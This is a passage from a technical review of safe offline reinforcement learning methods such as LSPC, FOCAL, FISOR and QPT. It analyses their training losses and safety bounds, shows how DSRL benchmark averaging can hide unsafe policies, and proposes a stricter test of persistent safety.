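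A decoder is also a continuous function. If some codes steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, some code between them must steer straight ahead. Few random codes may do this, but LSPC-O's second encoder can learn to choose one that does. Suppose left is −1 and right is +1, with equal rewards. If the decoder's loss is squared error, a code for either side has an average error of 2, while a code for straight ahead has an error of 1. Minimizing this loss therefore trains the second encoder to choose the code that hits the obstacle. LSPC-O can thus average two safe actions into an unsafe one, which a CVAE is supposed to avoid.

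Koirala and colleagues call the centre a "high-probability region", which is also misleading when a code has many numbers. A single normally distributed number falls between −0.25 and 0.25 about 20% of the time, but the probability that all 32 do is $3 \times 10^{-23}$. A typical code from the prior lies about 5.7 from the centre, whereas no code in LSPC-S's range is more than 1.4 away. If the decoder used all 32 numbers, it would have almost no training examples in the range LSPC-S relies on. In practice a CVAE often leaves unnecessary numbers unused, and if it uses only two, the range contains about 4% of codes.

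Koirala and colleagues found that LSPC-S stayed safe on two tasks when they varied $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 or replaced the lower expectile for cost with a plain average. LSPC-O was more fragile, and its cost rose with weaker cost weighting or the plain average. They suggest that the second encoder exploits errors in the decoder to gain reward. But LSPC-O could become less safe even with a perfect decoder, because its second loss contains no cost term. An unsafe logged action with a high reward gets a large weight, and only the limited range of codes stops the policy from imitating it.

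They also reversed the two roles on HalfCheetahVelocity, a simulated running task with a speed limit. They trained the CVAE to favour reward, then trained the second encoder to lower the cost. With a narrow range of codes, the second encoder could barely lower it. A wider range allowed a lower cost but also reduced the return. This result supports training the decoder on cost first, although it comes from a single task.

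### What LSPC's violation bound permits

Koirala and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy's expected discounted cost can exceed the limit:

$$V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2}\, C_m \left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$C_m$ is the largest possible cost of one step. $\varepsilon_1$ bounds the KL divergence of the learned policy from the safe policy that the CVAE represents, and $\varepsilon_2$ bounds the divergence of that safe policy from the optimal one. The proof assumes that the optimal policy meets the cost limit, so a policy close enough to it can't exceed the limit by much.

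With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$ and both distances at 0.01, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times (0.1 + 0.1)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

The largest possible discounted cost is 100, so every policy satisfies this bound. The permitted excess would be less than 100 only if both distances were below about 0.0000125.

Distances that small are unrealistic for a policy that improves on the safe one. In the warehouse, the best policy within the cost limit always takes the detour, which the CVAE generates 31% of the time. If LSPC-O learned this policy, its divergence from the safe policy would be $\log(1/0.31) \approx 1.17$. The other distance would be infinite, because the safe policy sometimes brakes and the best policy never does.

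Koirala and colleagues argue that their bound is tighter than earlier ones because, intuitively, the safe policy should be closer to the optimal policy than the behaviour policy is. The warehouse is a counterexample. The logged robot takes the detour half the time, so the optimal policy's divergence from the log is only 0.69. Cost weighting favours braking, even though the detour also meets the cost limit, and this moves the safe policy further from the optimal policy.

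According to another theorem, the violation shrinks to zero as the log grows, at a rate of $1/N^{0.25+v}$ for any positive $v$, where $N$ is the number of samples. This can't be right as stated, since choosing a larger $v$ would make the rate arbitrarily fast. The proof treats a quantity that converges to a normal distribution as if it converged to zero. It also replaces an average over the states that the optimal policy visits with an average over the logged states, a weakness like the one in FAWAC's proof. So the theorem doesn't show that a large log makes LSPC safe.

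### FOCAL's separate goals for feasible and infeasible states

FOCAL has no second encoder. Keswani and colleagues train the CVAE itself to seek reward in states it estimates to be feasible and to reduce the hazard value elsewhere. Let $\hat a$ be the decoder's reconstruction of a logged action $a$. The loss, apart from the KL term, is

$$\begin{cases} \|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0 \\ \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0 \end{cases}$$

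Training ignores all other transitions, including unsafe actions in feasible states.

Unlike advantage-weighted regression, this loss uses the slope of the value estimate. It shows the decoder which small change to a logged action would earn more reward or reduce the hazard, and the squared error keeps that change small. In a feasible state, the loss is lowest at

$$\hat a = a + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla_{\hat a} Q_r(s,\hat a)$$

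Keswani and colleagues set $\lambda_r$ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the reward values, so the target moves by 1.25 times the slope of the reward value divided by that average size. For example, if braking 1 m/s² less hard raises the reward value by 16% of its average size, the target shifts by 0.2 m/s².

Even a shift this small can turn a feasible action into an infeasible one. The car travelling at 8 m/s is 10 m from a wall. If it takes the logged action, braking at 2 m/s² for the next half second, and then brakes fully, it stops with about 13 cm to spare. If it instead takes the action that FOCAL trains its decoder to produce, braking at 1.8 m/s² for that half second, it needs about 8 cm more than the 10 m available, even with full braking afterwards.

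The loss has no hazard term in feasible states, because Keswani and colleagues did not want to sacrifice reward by pushing the policy far inside the feasible region. They prove that the target's hazard value is at most $\lambda_r L_r L_h / 2$, where $L_r$ and $L_h$ are the steepest slopes of the reward and hazard estimates. This bound is above zero, so it permits the result in the car example. It also covers only the training target, not the actions the deployed policy generates.

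FOCAL uses the slope of only one value for each transition, so it needs no explicit weighting of reward against hazard. A trade-off remains because the same network learns from both kinds of transition, and an update that raises reward in one state can change the network's actions in another. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRCORL, which instead adjusts the reward and cost gradients to balance the two aims. It learns the logged behaviour with a diffusion model and then extracts a simpler policy that runs faster.

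### The argument against exponential weights

Keswani and colleagues chose this loss because exponential weights magnify errors in the estimated advantages. If the error in an action's advantage is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the temperature is $\tau$, the variance of the weight divided by the square of its mean is $\exp(\sigma^2/\tau^2) - 1$. The variance of FOCAL's update is at most a constant times $\sigma^2$.

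| Error, in multiples of the temperature | Relative variance of the exponential weight | FOCAL's variance bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 54 | 4 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 9 |

In the last row, the weight's standard deviation is 90 times its mean, so the update depends mostly on chance. Errors of this size are plausible because FISOR's infeasible branch uses a temperature of 0.2, so a hazard error of 1, on a scale from −1 to 25, is five times the temperature.

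However, the theorem applies to weights without a cap. Practical methods cap the weights, which limits the variance but introduces bias, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. LSPC's cap, for example, gives the same weight to every action with an estimated advantage above 2.65.

FOCAL's bound has a weakness too. It assumes that the decoder adds random noise to each action, and its constant grows without limit as the noise shrinks. But in training, FOCAL evaluates the values at the decoder's exact output, so its update depends on errors in the values' slope with respect to the action. These errors can be large even when the values are accurate. For instance, an error of $0.01\sin(1000a)$ changes the value by at most 0.01 but the slope by up to 10.

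Independent experiments provide better support for the switch. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared advantage-weighted regression with a method that follows the slope of the value and uses an imitation term to stay close to the logged data. They used the same learned values for both methods and tuned each separately for every setting. The slope-based method did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking robot with varied, low-quality data, it scored 191 and weighted regression scored 99.

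Park and colleagues found that weighted regression overfitted a small log when its temperature was low, because a few transitions dominated training. A transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as nearly 3,000 transitions with a weight of $e^2$. They also point out that all the weights are positive, so if no state appears twice, a flexible enough network can memorise and reproduce every logged action, good or bad.

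Their tasks score only reward. They count it as an advantage that a policy can move beyond the logged actions by following the slope, while weighted regression stays among them. Moving beyond them earns more reward if the value estimate is right, but it is also a safety risk. In the warehouse, where the learner overestimates the reward value of an unlogged shortcut, following the slope could lead the robot toward the forbidden zone. FOCAL relies on the imitation term to keep such moves small and on the hazard values to reject the dangerous ones.

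### Narrowing the range of codes near danger

When FOCAL runs, it decodes 16 random codes and filters the resulting actions by hazard value. If no action passes the filter, it carries out the one with the lowest hazard value. The spread of the codes depends on the state:

$$\sigma_z(s) = \text{clip}_{[0.1,\,1]}\big(-V_h(s)\big)$$

A state with a hazard value of −1 gets the full spread of 1, and one with a value of −0.5 gets a spread of 0.5. For hazard values above −0.1, the spread stays at its minimum of 0.1. FOCAL also clips each number in the code to between −0.5 and 0.5, which reduces the difference between spreads of 0.5 and 1.

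Keswani and colleagues describe this as being more cautious near the boundary of the feasible region, but exact hazard values wouldn't have that effect. With $h = -1$ in safe states, a state has a hazard value of −1 whenever the best policy can avoid every violation, even if it has to brake immediately. The intermediate values come mainly from how the learner estimates $V_h$. With FOCAL's expectile of 0.9, a state where 15% of the logged actions lead to an immediate violation has a value of about −0.5, and at 25% the spread reaches its minimum. So in practice the spread reflects how often the logged controllers made dangerous choices in similar states, which is still a useful warning. On a simulated hopping robot, it applied in most of the visited states, as half had a spread between the two limits and 39% had the minimum.

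A smaller spread doesn't always make the policy safer. Suppose codes below −0.05 steer left around an obstacle, codes above 0.05 steer right, and those in between head for it. With a spread of 1, only 4% of codes head for the obstacle, but with a spread of 0.1, 38% do. Some of 16 candidates will almost certainly still steer around the obstacle, so the robot can avoid it if the hazard values are accurate.

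Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive spread with three fixed ones. The table gives the normalised return, with the normalised cost in brackets.

| Spread | CarGoal1 | DroneRun | AntVelocity | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 (0.80) | 0.58 (0.58) | 0.81 (0.00) | 0.83 (0.00) |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.59 (1.43) | 0.58 (1.33) | 0.74 (0.00) | 0.75 (0.00) |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.62 (1.36) | 0.56 (1.26) | 0.77 (0.00) | 0.82 (0.00) |
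| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.62 (1.63) | 0.56 (0.80) | 0.76 (0.00) | 0.82 (0.00) |

Only the adaptive spread met the cost limit on all four tasks. On DroneRun, the narrowest fixed spread had the highest cost, which seems to conflict with the idea that central codes are safest. The differences are uncertain, though, because FOCAL's cost on DroneRun had a standard deviation of 0.38 across three training runs, more than the gap between the adaptive spread and a fixed spread of 1.

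### Which parts of FOCAL matter?

To test the training loss, Keswani and colleagues replaced it with advantage-weighted regression, using FISOR's caps on the weights and leaving the rest of FOCAL unchanged. On both tasks, AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the weighted version's cost fluctuated more and exceeded the limit several times during training, while the original's stayed below it. Stability is valuable offline because a designer can't test each version of a policy and keep the safest one. Two tasks are too few to show that the result holds generally, but the experiment does include the caps that the variance theorem leaves out.

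The number of candidates affected return and cost differently from task to task. On the hopping robot, increasing it from 1 to 16 raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered the cost from 0.40 to zero. On a simulated two-legged walker, increasing it from 1 to 64 lowered the cost from 0.50 to 0.31 but also reduced the return from 0.75 to 0.69. FOCAL met the cost limit on all five tasks even with one candidate, and therefore no filtering, so the filter wasn't necessary to meet the limit on these tasks.

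Another test restored the transitions that FOCAL excludes because the state has a positive hazard value but the logged action doesn't. On AntVelocity they made up less than 5% of each training batch, and including them hardly changed the results.

The filter can only be as good as the hazard values. Keswani and colleagues checked these values on the actions FOCAL took, counting a step as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. FOCAL had classed the action as feasible in 12.5% of unsafe steps on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun. Not all of these are errors in the hazard value, because a step with a harmless action also counts as unsafe if the policy makes a mistake much later that leads to a violation.

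The opposite error was also common. FOCAL takes an action with a positive hazard value only when all 16 candidates have one. It took such actions in 32% of the safe steps on DroneRun and 31% on AntCircle, giving up reward in those steps to avoid violations that did not occur.

### Speed

A CVAE decodes an action in a single pass, while FISOR's diffusion model needs several passes to remove noise. Keswani and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of the simulated walker, including the simulation itself. FOCAL averaged 1.43 milliseconds per step and FISOR about 18. Both are fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions per second, but on similar hardware only FOCAL could control a robot that needs a new action every 10 milliseconds. CPQ and COptiDICE took less than 1 millisecond per step but exceeded the cost limit on this task.

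## Do benchmark results show that the policies stay safe?

FISOR, LSPC and FOCAL each passed every task in the experiments that introduced them. A policy passes a task if its average cost per episode is within a set limit, which differs between the papers. When Keswani and colleagues tested LSPC in 2026 under stricter limits than its designers had used, it failed 11 of 26 tasks. The original LSPC policies would also have failed 11 tasks under the stricter limits, but only six of those tasks were the same, because the new training runs produced different policies.

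### Two versions of the DSRL test

Liu and colleagues, who created the DSRL benchmark, make safety their first criterion for judging an algorithm and define it as never violating a safety constraint. Their score, however, measures average cost. They evaluate each method under three cost limits with three random seeds, run 20 episodes each time, and average the normalised costs. The limits are 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. They use three limits to test whether a method can adapt to different safety requirements.

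Averaging over limits lets a good score under a loose limit offset a failure under a strict one. Suppose a policy ignores the limit and has a cost of 17 per episode. Its normalised cost is 1.70 under a limit of 10, 0.85 under 20 and 0.43 under 40. The average is 0.99, so the policy passes even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

Zheng and colleagues made the test stricter to imitate safety-critical applications. They used a single limit for each task, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families, and again ran 20 episodes for each of three seeds. FISOR passed all 26 tasks. Keswani and colleagues used the same limits and number of episodes for FOCAL, which also passed all 26.

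Koirala and colleagues kept the three original limits when they introduced LSPC. LSPC-O, the version that pursues reward, passed all 28 of their tasks, and its highest normalised cost was 0.62. Its average return on MetaDrive was 0.72, twice FISOR's 0.36. LSPC-S, the version meant to be more conservative, failed one task, Walker2dVelocity, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs under a speed limit. LSPC-S had a cost of 1.28 on that task, compared with 0.02 for LSPC-O.

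The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Keswani and colleagues left out CarPush1 and CarPush2, on which Zheng and colleagues had tested FISOR, and added two speed-limit tasks. None of the three main comparisons includes the benchmark's other ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On one of these, PointButton2, all seven methods that Liu and colleagues compared exceeded the limit.

### Converting the scores to cost per episode

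LSPC trains one policy whatever the limit, so its scores under the two tests can be compared by converting them to cost per episode. If a policy has an average cost of $C$ per episode on a MetaDrive or Bullet-Safety-Gym task, its score under the original test is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{10} + \frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40}\right) \approx \frac{C}{17.1}$$

For Safety-Gymnasium, where the limits are twice as high, the score is $C/34.3$. A policy that ignores the limit can therefore pass the original test with up to 3.4 times the cost that the strict test allows. If it scores above 0.29 on the original test, it fails the strict one.

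Policies that imitate the whole log provide a check on this conversion, because they don't use a cost limit either. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, their average normalised cost was 3.36 in the original test and 10.58 in the strict test. These scores correspond to costs of 58 and 53 per episode, so the policies behaved similarly on average even though the strict test's score is about three times as high.

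The conversion would be wrong for methods such as the Constrained Decision Transformer, which takes the cost limit as an input and may behave differently under each limit.

By this calculation, LSPC-O would have exceeded the strict limits on 11 of FOCAL's 26 tasks even if every policy had behaved as Koirala and colleagues reported. It would also have failed both CarPush tasks, with costs of about 11 and 21 against a limit of 10. LSPC's original perfect record therefore depended on the looser test.

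The table compares the original results with the re-run by Keswani and colleagues on eight of the shared tasks.

| Task | Strict limit | Cost per episode, original | Cost per episode, re-run | Return, original | Return, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasySparse | 5 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| HardMean | 5 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| CarRun | 5 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DroneCircle | 5 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
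| AntRun | 5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| CarGoal1 | 10 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CarButton1 | 10 | 3.8 | 33.6 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| AntVelocity | 10 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On EasySparse, a MetaDrive task with simple roads and light traffic, LSPC's cost score rose from 0.46 to 1.57 entirely because the cost limit changed. Both scores correspond to a cost of about 7.9 per episode. The policies still differed, since the return fell from 0.71 to 0.50 and the choice of limit doesn't affect return.

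On CarRun the average cost rose from about 2 in the original result to 10.3 in the re-run. This is only weak evidence of a failure to reproduce the result, because the re-run's three policies had a standard deviation of 5.2, and a 95% confidence interval around their average extends down to zero. The DroneCircle results are harder to attribute to chance, because the re-run had no measurable cost and a return of 0.34 with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

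Different settings might explain the DroneCircle result. Koirala and colleagues widened LSPC's range of latent codes on that task to earn more reward, and a narrower range would reduce both return and cost. But Keswani and colleagues say they used the official code and the reported settings.

LSPC exceeds the strict limits on six tasks in both the original results and the re-run: CarButton2, CarGoal1, CarGoal2, EasySparse, EasyDense and HardSparse. It exceeds them on five other tasks only in the original results, and on another five only in the re-run. The results establish fairly well that LSPC fails many tasks under the strict limits, but not which tasks it fails.

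### Which FISOR results are new?

FISOR's results have less independent support than they seem to. In FOCAL's comparison, FISOR's average returns and costs match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places on all 24 tasks that the two papers share. Separate training runs would almost never produce the same 48 numbers, so these are probably the 2024 scores, although Keswani and colleagues write that they used FISOR's official code. The standard deviations are also inconsistent. When FISOR is trained on the full DroneCircle dataset, its return has a standard deviation of 0.04 in the main comparison and 0.12 in another experiment, with the same average.

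Koirala and colleagues say that they used FISOR's published results, and their figures confirm the conversion. FISOR's score of 0.55 on DroneRun under a limit of 5 is a cost of 2.75 per episode, which becomes 0.16 in the original test, as they report. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks from the 2024 paper, though, the converted costs are about half what they should be. This would happen if they had assumed the 2024 limit was 5 instead of 10. The mistake favours FISOR, but correcting it would not turn any of its passes into failures under the three-limit test. The FISOR averages in the FAWAC paper also match the converted 2024 scores.

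The later tests of FISOR and LSPC differ in how much new evidence they provide:

| Paper | Method tested | New runs or earlier scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues (2025) | FISOR | New, judging by the AntRun result | Cost of 2.31 on AntRun, compared with 0.03 in 2024 |
| Tayal and colleagues (2026) | FISOR | New | Within the limit on ten tasks, but an average return of 0.25 instead of 0.42 |
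| Wang and Zhang (2026) | FISOR | Probably new, since the averages differ | Average returns of 0.43 and 0.40, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 |
| Keswani and colleagues | FISOR | Probably the 2024 scores on 24 tasks, new on two | Within the limit on all 26 tasks |
| Keswani and colleagues | LSPC | New | Over the limit on 11 of 26 tasks |

The choice of cost limit can't explain the AntRun result. The 2024 score corresponds to a cost of 0.15 per episode, and a policy with that cost would score 2.31 only if the limit were about 0.06. Tayal and colleagues measured no cost on the same task, but their return was 0.16, not 0.45. Three groups therefore obtained FISOR policies that behaved quite differently on AntRun.

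FISOR's perfect record under the strict limits may not extend to HopperVelocity and Walker2dVelocity, the two tasks that Zheng and colleagues left out of their main comparison. Keswani and colleagues report that FISOR's costs on these tasks were 5.5 and 9.7 per episode, both under the limit of 10. But FISOR's scores in the LSPC paper convert to about 11 and 12, both over the limit.

### What an average over three training runs can hide

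The published scores combine policies from different training runs, but an engineer would deploy only one of them. On CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach goals while avoiding hazards, FOCAL passed with a normalised cost of 0.65, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 1.10.

These two numbers nearly determine the three results. The costs add up to about 1.95 and none can be negative, so the standard deviation can reach 1.10 only if almost the whole total came from one run. That run's policy must have had a normalised cost of about 1.9, or 19 per episode, while the other two had almost none. FOCAL passed the task even though one of its three policies had nearly twice the permitted cost.

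Similar arithmetic reveals other failures. If three numbers have a standard deviation of $s$, at least one of them lies $s/\sqrt{3}$ or more above their average. On CarButton2, FOCAL's cost was 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so at least one policy had a cost of at least

$$0.91 + \frac{0.41}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.15$$

The published figures imply that at least one FOCAL policy exceeded the limit on each of five of the 26 tasks: CarButton2, CarGoal2, EasyMean, HardSparse and HardMean. For EasyMean, the calculation also relies on the fact that costs can't be negative. Other policies may have exceeded the limit too, since this method finds only certain failures. If the standard deviations for FISOR are correct, at least one of its policies also exceeded the limit on CarGoal1, and at least one did on Walker2dVelocity.

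An engineer who can't test the three CarGoal2 policies before deployment would have to rely on the learned hazard and cost values to identify the unsafe one, but those values may contain the errors that made it unsafe.

### How many episodes contain a violation?

FISOR's average cost was above zero on 19 of the 26 tasks, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as "the only method that can guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks". Some of these violations may have been unavoidable, if an episode began in an infeasible state. Even so, the results support a claim of low average cost, not a guarantee of safety. Keswani and colleagues don't claim that their results show safety at every state.

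An average cost doesn't determine how many episodes contain a violation, but FOCAL's additional tests contain enough information to estimate a minimum. When Keswani and colleagues checked FOCAL's hazard values, they counted a step as unsafe if a violation occurred then or later in the episode. They don't state what share of steps was unsafe, but it follows from three rates that they do report:

- $f$, the share of unsafe steps that the hazard value classed as feasible
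- $n$, the share of safe steps that it classed as infeasible
- $p$, the share of steps classed as feasible that were in fact safe

If $u$ is the share of all steps that were unsafe, then

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{(1-n)(1-p)}{f\,p}$$

On CarCircle the rates were $f = 0.125$, $n = 0.219$ and $p = 0.970$, so about 16% of the steps were unsafe. An episode with no violation contains no unsafe steps, so if all episodes have the same length, at least 16% of them contained a violation. The true share is probably higher, because an episode whose only violation comes halfway through has only half its steps counted as unsafe.

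| Task | FOCAL's normalised cost in the main comparison | Minimum share of episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 0.58 | about 13% |
| CarCircle | 0.00 | about 16% |
| AntCircle | 0.76 | about 26% |

All three tasks count as passes. The CarCircle result is the most surprising, because its normalised cost in the main comparison is 0.00. If each violation has a cost of 1 and 16% of episodes contain one, the normalised cost should be at least 0.03. The two experiments must have produced different behaviour, perhaps because they used different training runs or starting states. Either way, the 0.00 doesn't mean that FOCAL reliably avoids violations on this task.

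The same check found no violations in 20,000 steps per task on AntVelocity and SwimmerVelocity. These results are encouraging, but the number of episodes is small. If a policy has a probability $q$ of violating the constraint in an episode, the chance of seeing no violation in 60 independent episodes is $(1-q)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 4.9%. Sixty episodes without a violation are therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation in about one episode in 20. For a single policy with 20 such episodes, the upper bound on $q$ is about 14%.

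A published cost of 0.00 may not even mean that all 60 episodes had zero cost. When costs are divided by a limit of 10, an average below 0.05 per episode rounds to 0.00, so the 60 episodes could have a total cost of 2.

The bound of 4.9% also treats all 60 episodes as tests of the same policy, although they come from three policies. An estimate of how often training produces an unsafe policy therefore has a sample size of only three. Even if all three policies were perfectly safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe one would be 63%. More episodes would improve the estimate for each policy, but only more training runs could reduce the uncertainty about how often training produces an unsafe one.

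### Methods that allow a limited number of violations

Several newer methods are designed to maximize reward within a total cost limit rather than to prevent every violation. The DSRL test suits them well because it measures average total cost, which they are designed to control.

The methods enforce the cost limit in different ways. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* adapts the weight on cost during training, DRCORL balances the reward and cost gradients, and Brahmanage and Kumar's method tracks the remaining cost budget.

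*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces QPT, which builds on the Constrained Decision Transformer. Like that model, QPT takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, so an operator can change the cost target at deployment without retraining the policy.

A network that only imitates the log may copy unsafe behaviour. It may also fail to join the safe part of one trajectory to the rewarding part of another. Hu and colleagues therefore add learned action values to the training loss:

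$$\text{imitation error} \;-\; \alpha_1 Q_r(s,\hat a) \;+\; \alpha_2 Q_c(s,\hat a)$$

where $\hat a$ is the action that the network predicts. The second term encourages actions with a high expected reward, and the third discourages actions with a high expected cost. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are adjusted for the average size of each value. At deployment, QPT uses the cost values to check which candidate actions fit the limit, and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

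Sometimes the reward and cost targets are incompatible. Suppose an operator asks for a reward of 100 with a cost of at most 10, but the best logged trajectory within that cost limit has a reward of 70 and a cost of 8. QPT adds a copy of this trajectory to the training data, relabeled with a reward target of 100 and a cost target of 10. The network then learns to imitate this trajectory when given those targets.

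Hu and colleagues report that QPT outperforms earlier methods across all 38 DSRL tasks and adapts well to new cost limits. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the outcomes of actions are almost deterministic.

QPT's training could make it underestimate danger. According to the formulas in the QPT paper, the training target uses the lower of two estimates for both reward and cost, which is cautious for reward but optimistic for cost. If the two cost estimates for the next state are 4 and 7, QPT uses the 4 to update its cost estimates for earlier actions. FISOR, LSPC and FOCAL also train two networks per value and use the lower estimate for reward, but they use the higher one for cost or hazard.

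Hu and colleagues describe the aim of safe offline reinforcement learning as zero violations at deployment, but the problem they solve limits only the expected total cost, so even a perfect solution may reach that limit. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 10, a policy with a normalised cost of 1 averages ten unsafe steps per episode. A higher return for QPT than for FISOR at the same limit therefore doesn't show that QPT avoids violations better, since it may have gained the extra reward by allowing more of them.

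### How to test for persistent safety

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs better performance metrics. A test of persistent safety would measure how often a trained policy violates the constraint when it starts from a state where a safe course of action exists.

The starting states should include some near the boundary of the feasible region. For the car 10 m from a wall, the highest feasible speed is about 8.9 m/s. A policy that waits a second before braking fully would stop in time from 3 m/s but crash from 8 m/s. A test at only low speeds would miss this fault. Results should also be separated by distance from the boundary, because many easy starts could hide failures in the difficult ones.

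The tester must first establish which starting states are feasible. In a small system, a numerical solution on a grid can do this, as in Wang and Zhang's steering test. In a larger simulator, the tester can save a state and search for a sequence of actions that avoids every violation. If the system has no random outcomes, finding one proves that the state is feasible for the length of that sequence. If the search finds none, the state may still be feasible, because the search may have missed a safe sequence. The tester should report results for these states separately rather than discard them, since they are likely to be the hardest.

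Each run should continue until the first violation or until a time limit long enough for slow hazards to appear. The time limit strongly affects the result. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at each step, about 2% of 200-step runs will contain one, compared with about 10% of 1,000-step runs. Recording the time of the first violation lets researchers compare policies over the same period. The total cost is also worth recording because it shows whether a policy recovers after a violation or keeps violating the constraint.

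The test should also measure how often the learner classifies an infeasible state as feasible. FOCAL's check doesn't isolate this error, because its unsafe steps include some from which the policy could still have avoided the violation. Searching for a safe continuation from each recorded state would show when the violation became unavoidable. If the hazard value was still negative after that point, the classifier was wrong, but if it was positive, the error was in the policy's earlier actions.

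In simulators with random events, such as traffic in MetaDrive, even the best policy may not always be able to avoid a violation. The tester would then need to compare the learned policy with the safest available controller, using the same starting states and random events. The results also need to include the return, because a car that never moves would pass many safety tests.

To show with 95% confidence that a policy violates the constraint in fewer than 1% of episodes, a tester needs 299 episodes without a violation, or 2,995 for a risk below 0.1%. Each trained policy needs this many episodes of its own, because pooled results could hide a bad policy like FOCAL's on CarGoal2. The number of training runs should also increase. If ten runs all produced policies that passed, the upper bound on the share of runs that fail would be 26%, compared with 63% for three.

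This would be practical for many of the benchmark tasks. At the speeds measured on the simulated walker, 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 1.2 hours for FOCAL and 15 hours for FISOR, although the episodes could run in parallel. By comparison, training a single FOCAL policy takes about three hours.

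## What happens when the data are scarce, one-sided or unlike the real system?

The DSRL logs are more helpful than many real ones. They contain plenty of safe and unsafe behaviour, and the simulators that produced them are also used to test the finished policies. In a real log, almost every high-reward run may have broken the safety rules. If an operator always stepped in before an accident, the log may contain no violations. The system may also have changed since the log was recorded.

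### Logs in which high reward comes from unsafe behaviour

A *tempting dataset* consists mostly of high-reward trajectories that violate the safety constraint. For example, a delivery company's logs might come mostly from drivers who delivered quickly by speeding. Koirala and colleagues made such datasets for six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks by randomly removing 90% of the trajectories with a cost between 0 and 30. They set the cost limit to 20, so this removed most of the trajectories that met it.

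FAWAC's derivation assumes that every logged state is feasible, which is unrealistic here because a policy close to the log will usually exceed the limit. FAWAC-T, a variant for tempting datasets, makes the opposite assumption. It treats every logged state as infeasible, so it tries only to reduce cost. Each logged action gets the weight

$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(-\frac{A_c(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The weight does not include reward. Koirala and colleagues argue that reward isn't needed there, because even the lower-cost actions in a tempting log come mostly from high-reward runs.

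The formula also lacks the penalty multiplier of FAWAC-M and FAWAC-P, so only the temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy avoids cost. At $\lambda = 2$, the value Koirala and colleagues give for their experiments, an action that causes one more violation than another gets 61% of the other's weight. This is a mild preference, so FAWAC-T's results may have depended on larger differences in future cost or a lower temperature.

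The table gives the normalised return, with the normalised cost in brackets. The OASIS method (2024) reshapes the distribution of the training data.

| Task | Imitation of the log | FISOR | OASIS | FAWAC-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.55 (2.04) | 0.17 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.79) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| CarRun | 0.94 (1.50) | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.85 (0.02) | 0.97 (0.13) |
| DroneRun | 0.62 (3.48) | 0.44 (2.52) | 0.13 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.12) |
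| BallCircle | 0.73 (2.53) | 0.28 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.61 (0.89) |
| CarCircle | 0.59 (3.39) | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.76 (0.89) | 0.42 (0.63) |
| DroneCircle | 0.82 (3.29) | 0.49 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.79) |
| Average | 0.71 (2.71) | 0.41 (0.48) | 0.55 (0.53) | 0.56 (0.46) |

FAWAC-T and OASIS passed all six tasks. FISOR failed DroneRun, with a cost of about 50 per episode. Its cost was less than 3 when Zheng and colleagues trained it on the full log. The other soft-constraint methods in the comparison each failed at least four tasks.

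FISOR and FAWAC-T have almost the same average cost only because FISOR's cost on DroneRun is high. Without that task, FISOR's average is 0.07 and FAWAC-T's is 0.53. The limit of 20 also favours FAWAC-T. Neither method uses the limit in training, so their costs can be compared with the limit of 5 from the stricter version of the benchmark. FISOR would still fail only DroneRun, while FAWAC-T would fail all three Circle tasks, with costs of about 13 to 18 per episode.

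Koirala and colleagues didn't report results for FAWAC-P on these datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that removing reward from the weight was necessary. An engineer can tell when FAWAC-T might be appropriate from the log alone, by counting the trajectories that meet the cost limit.

### Logs with few or no violations

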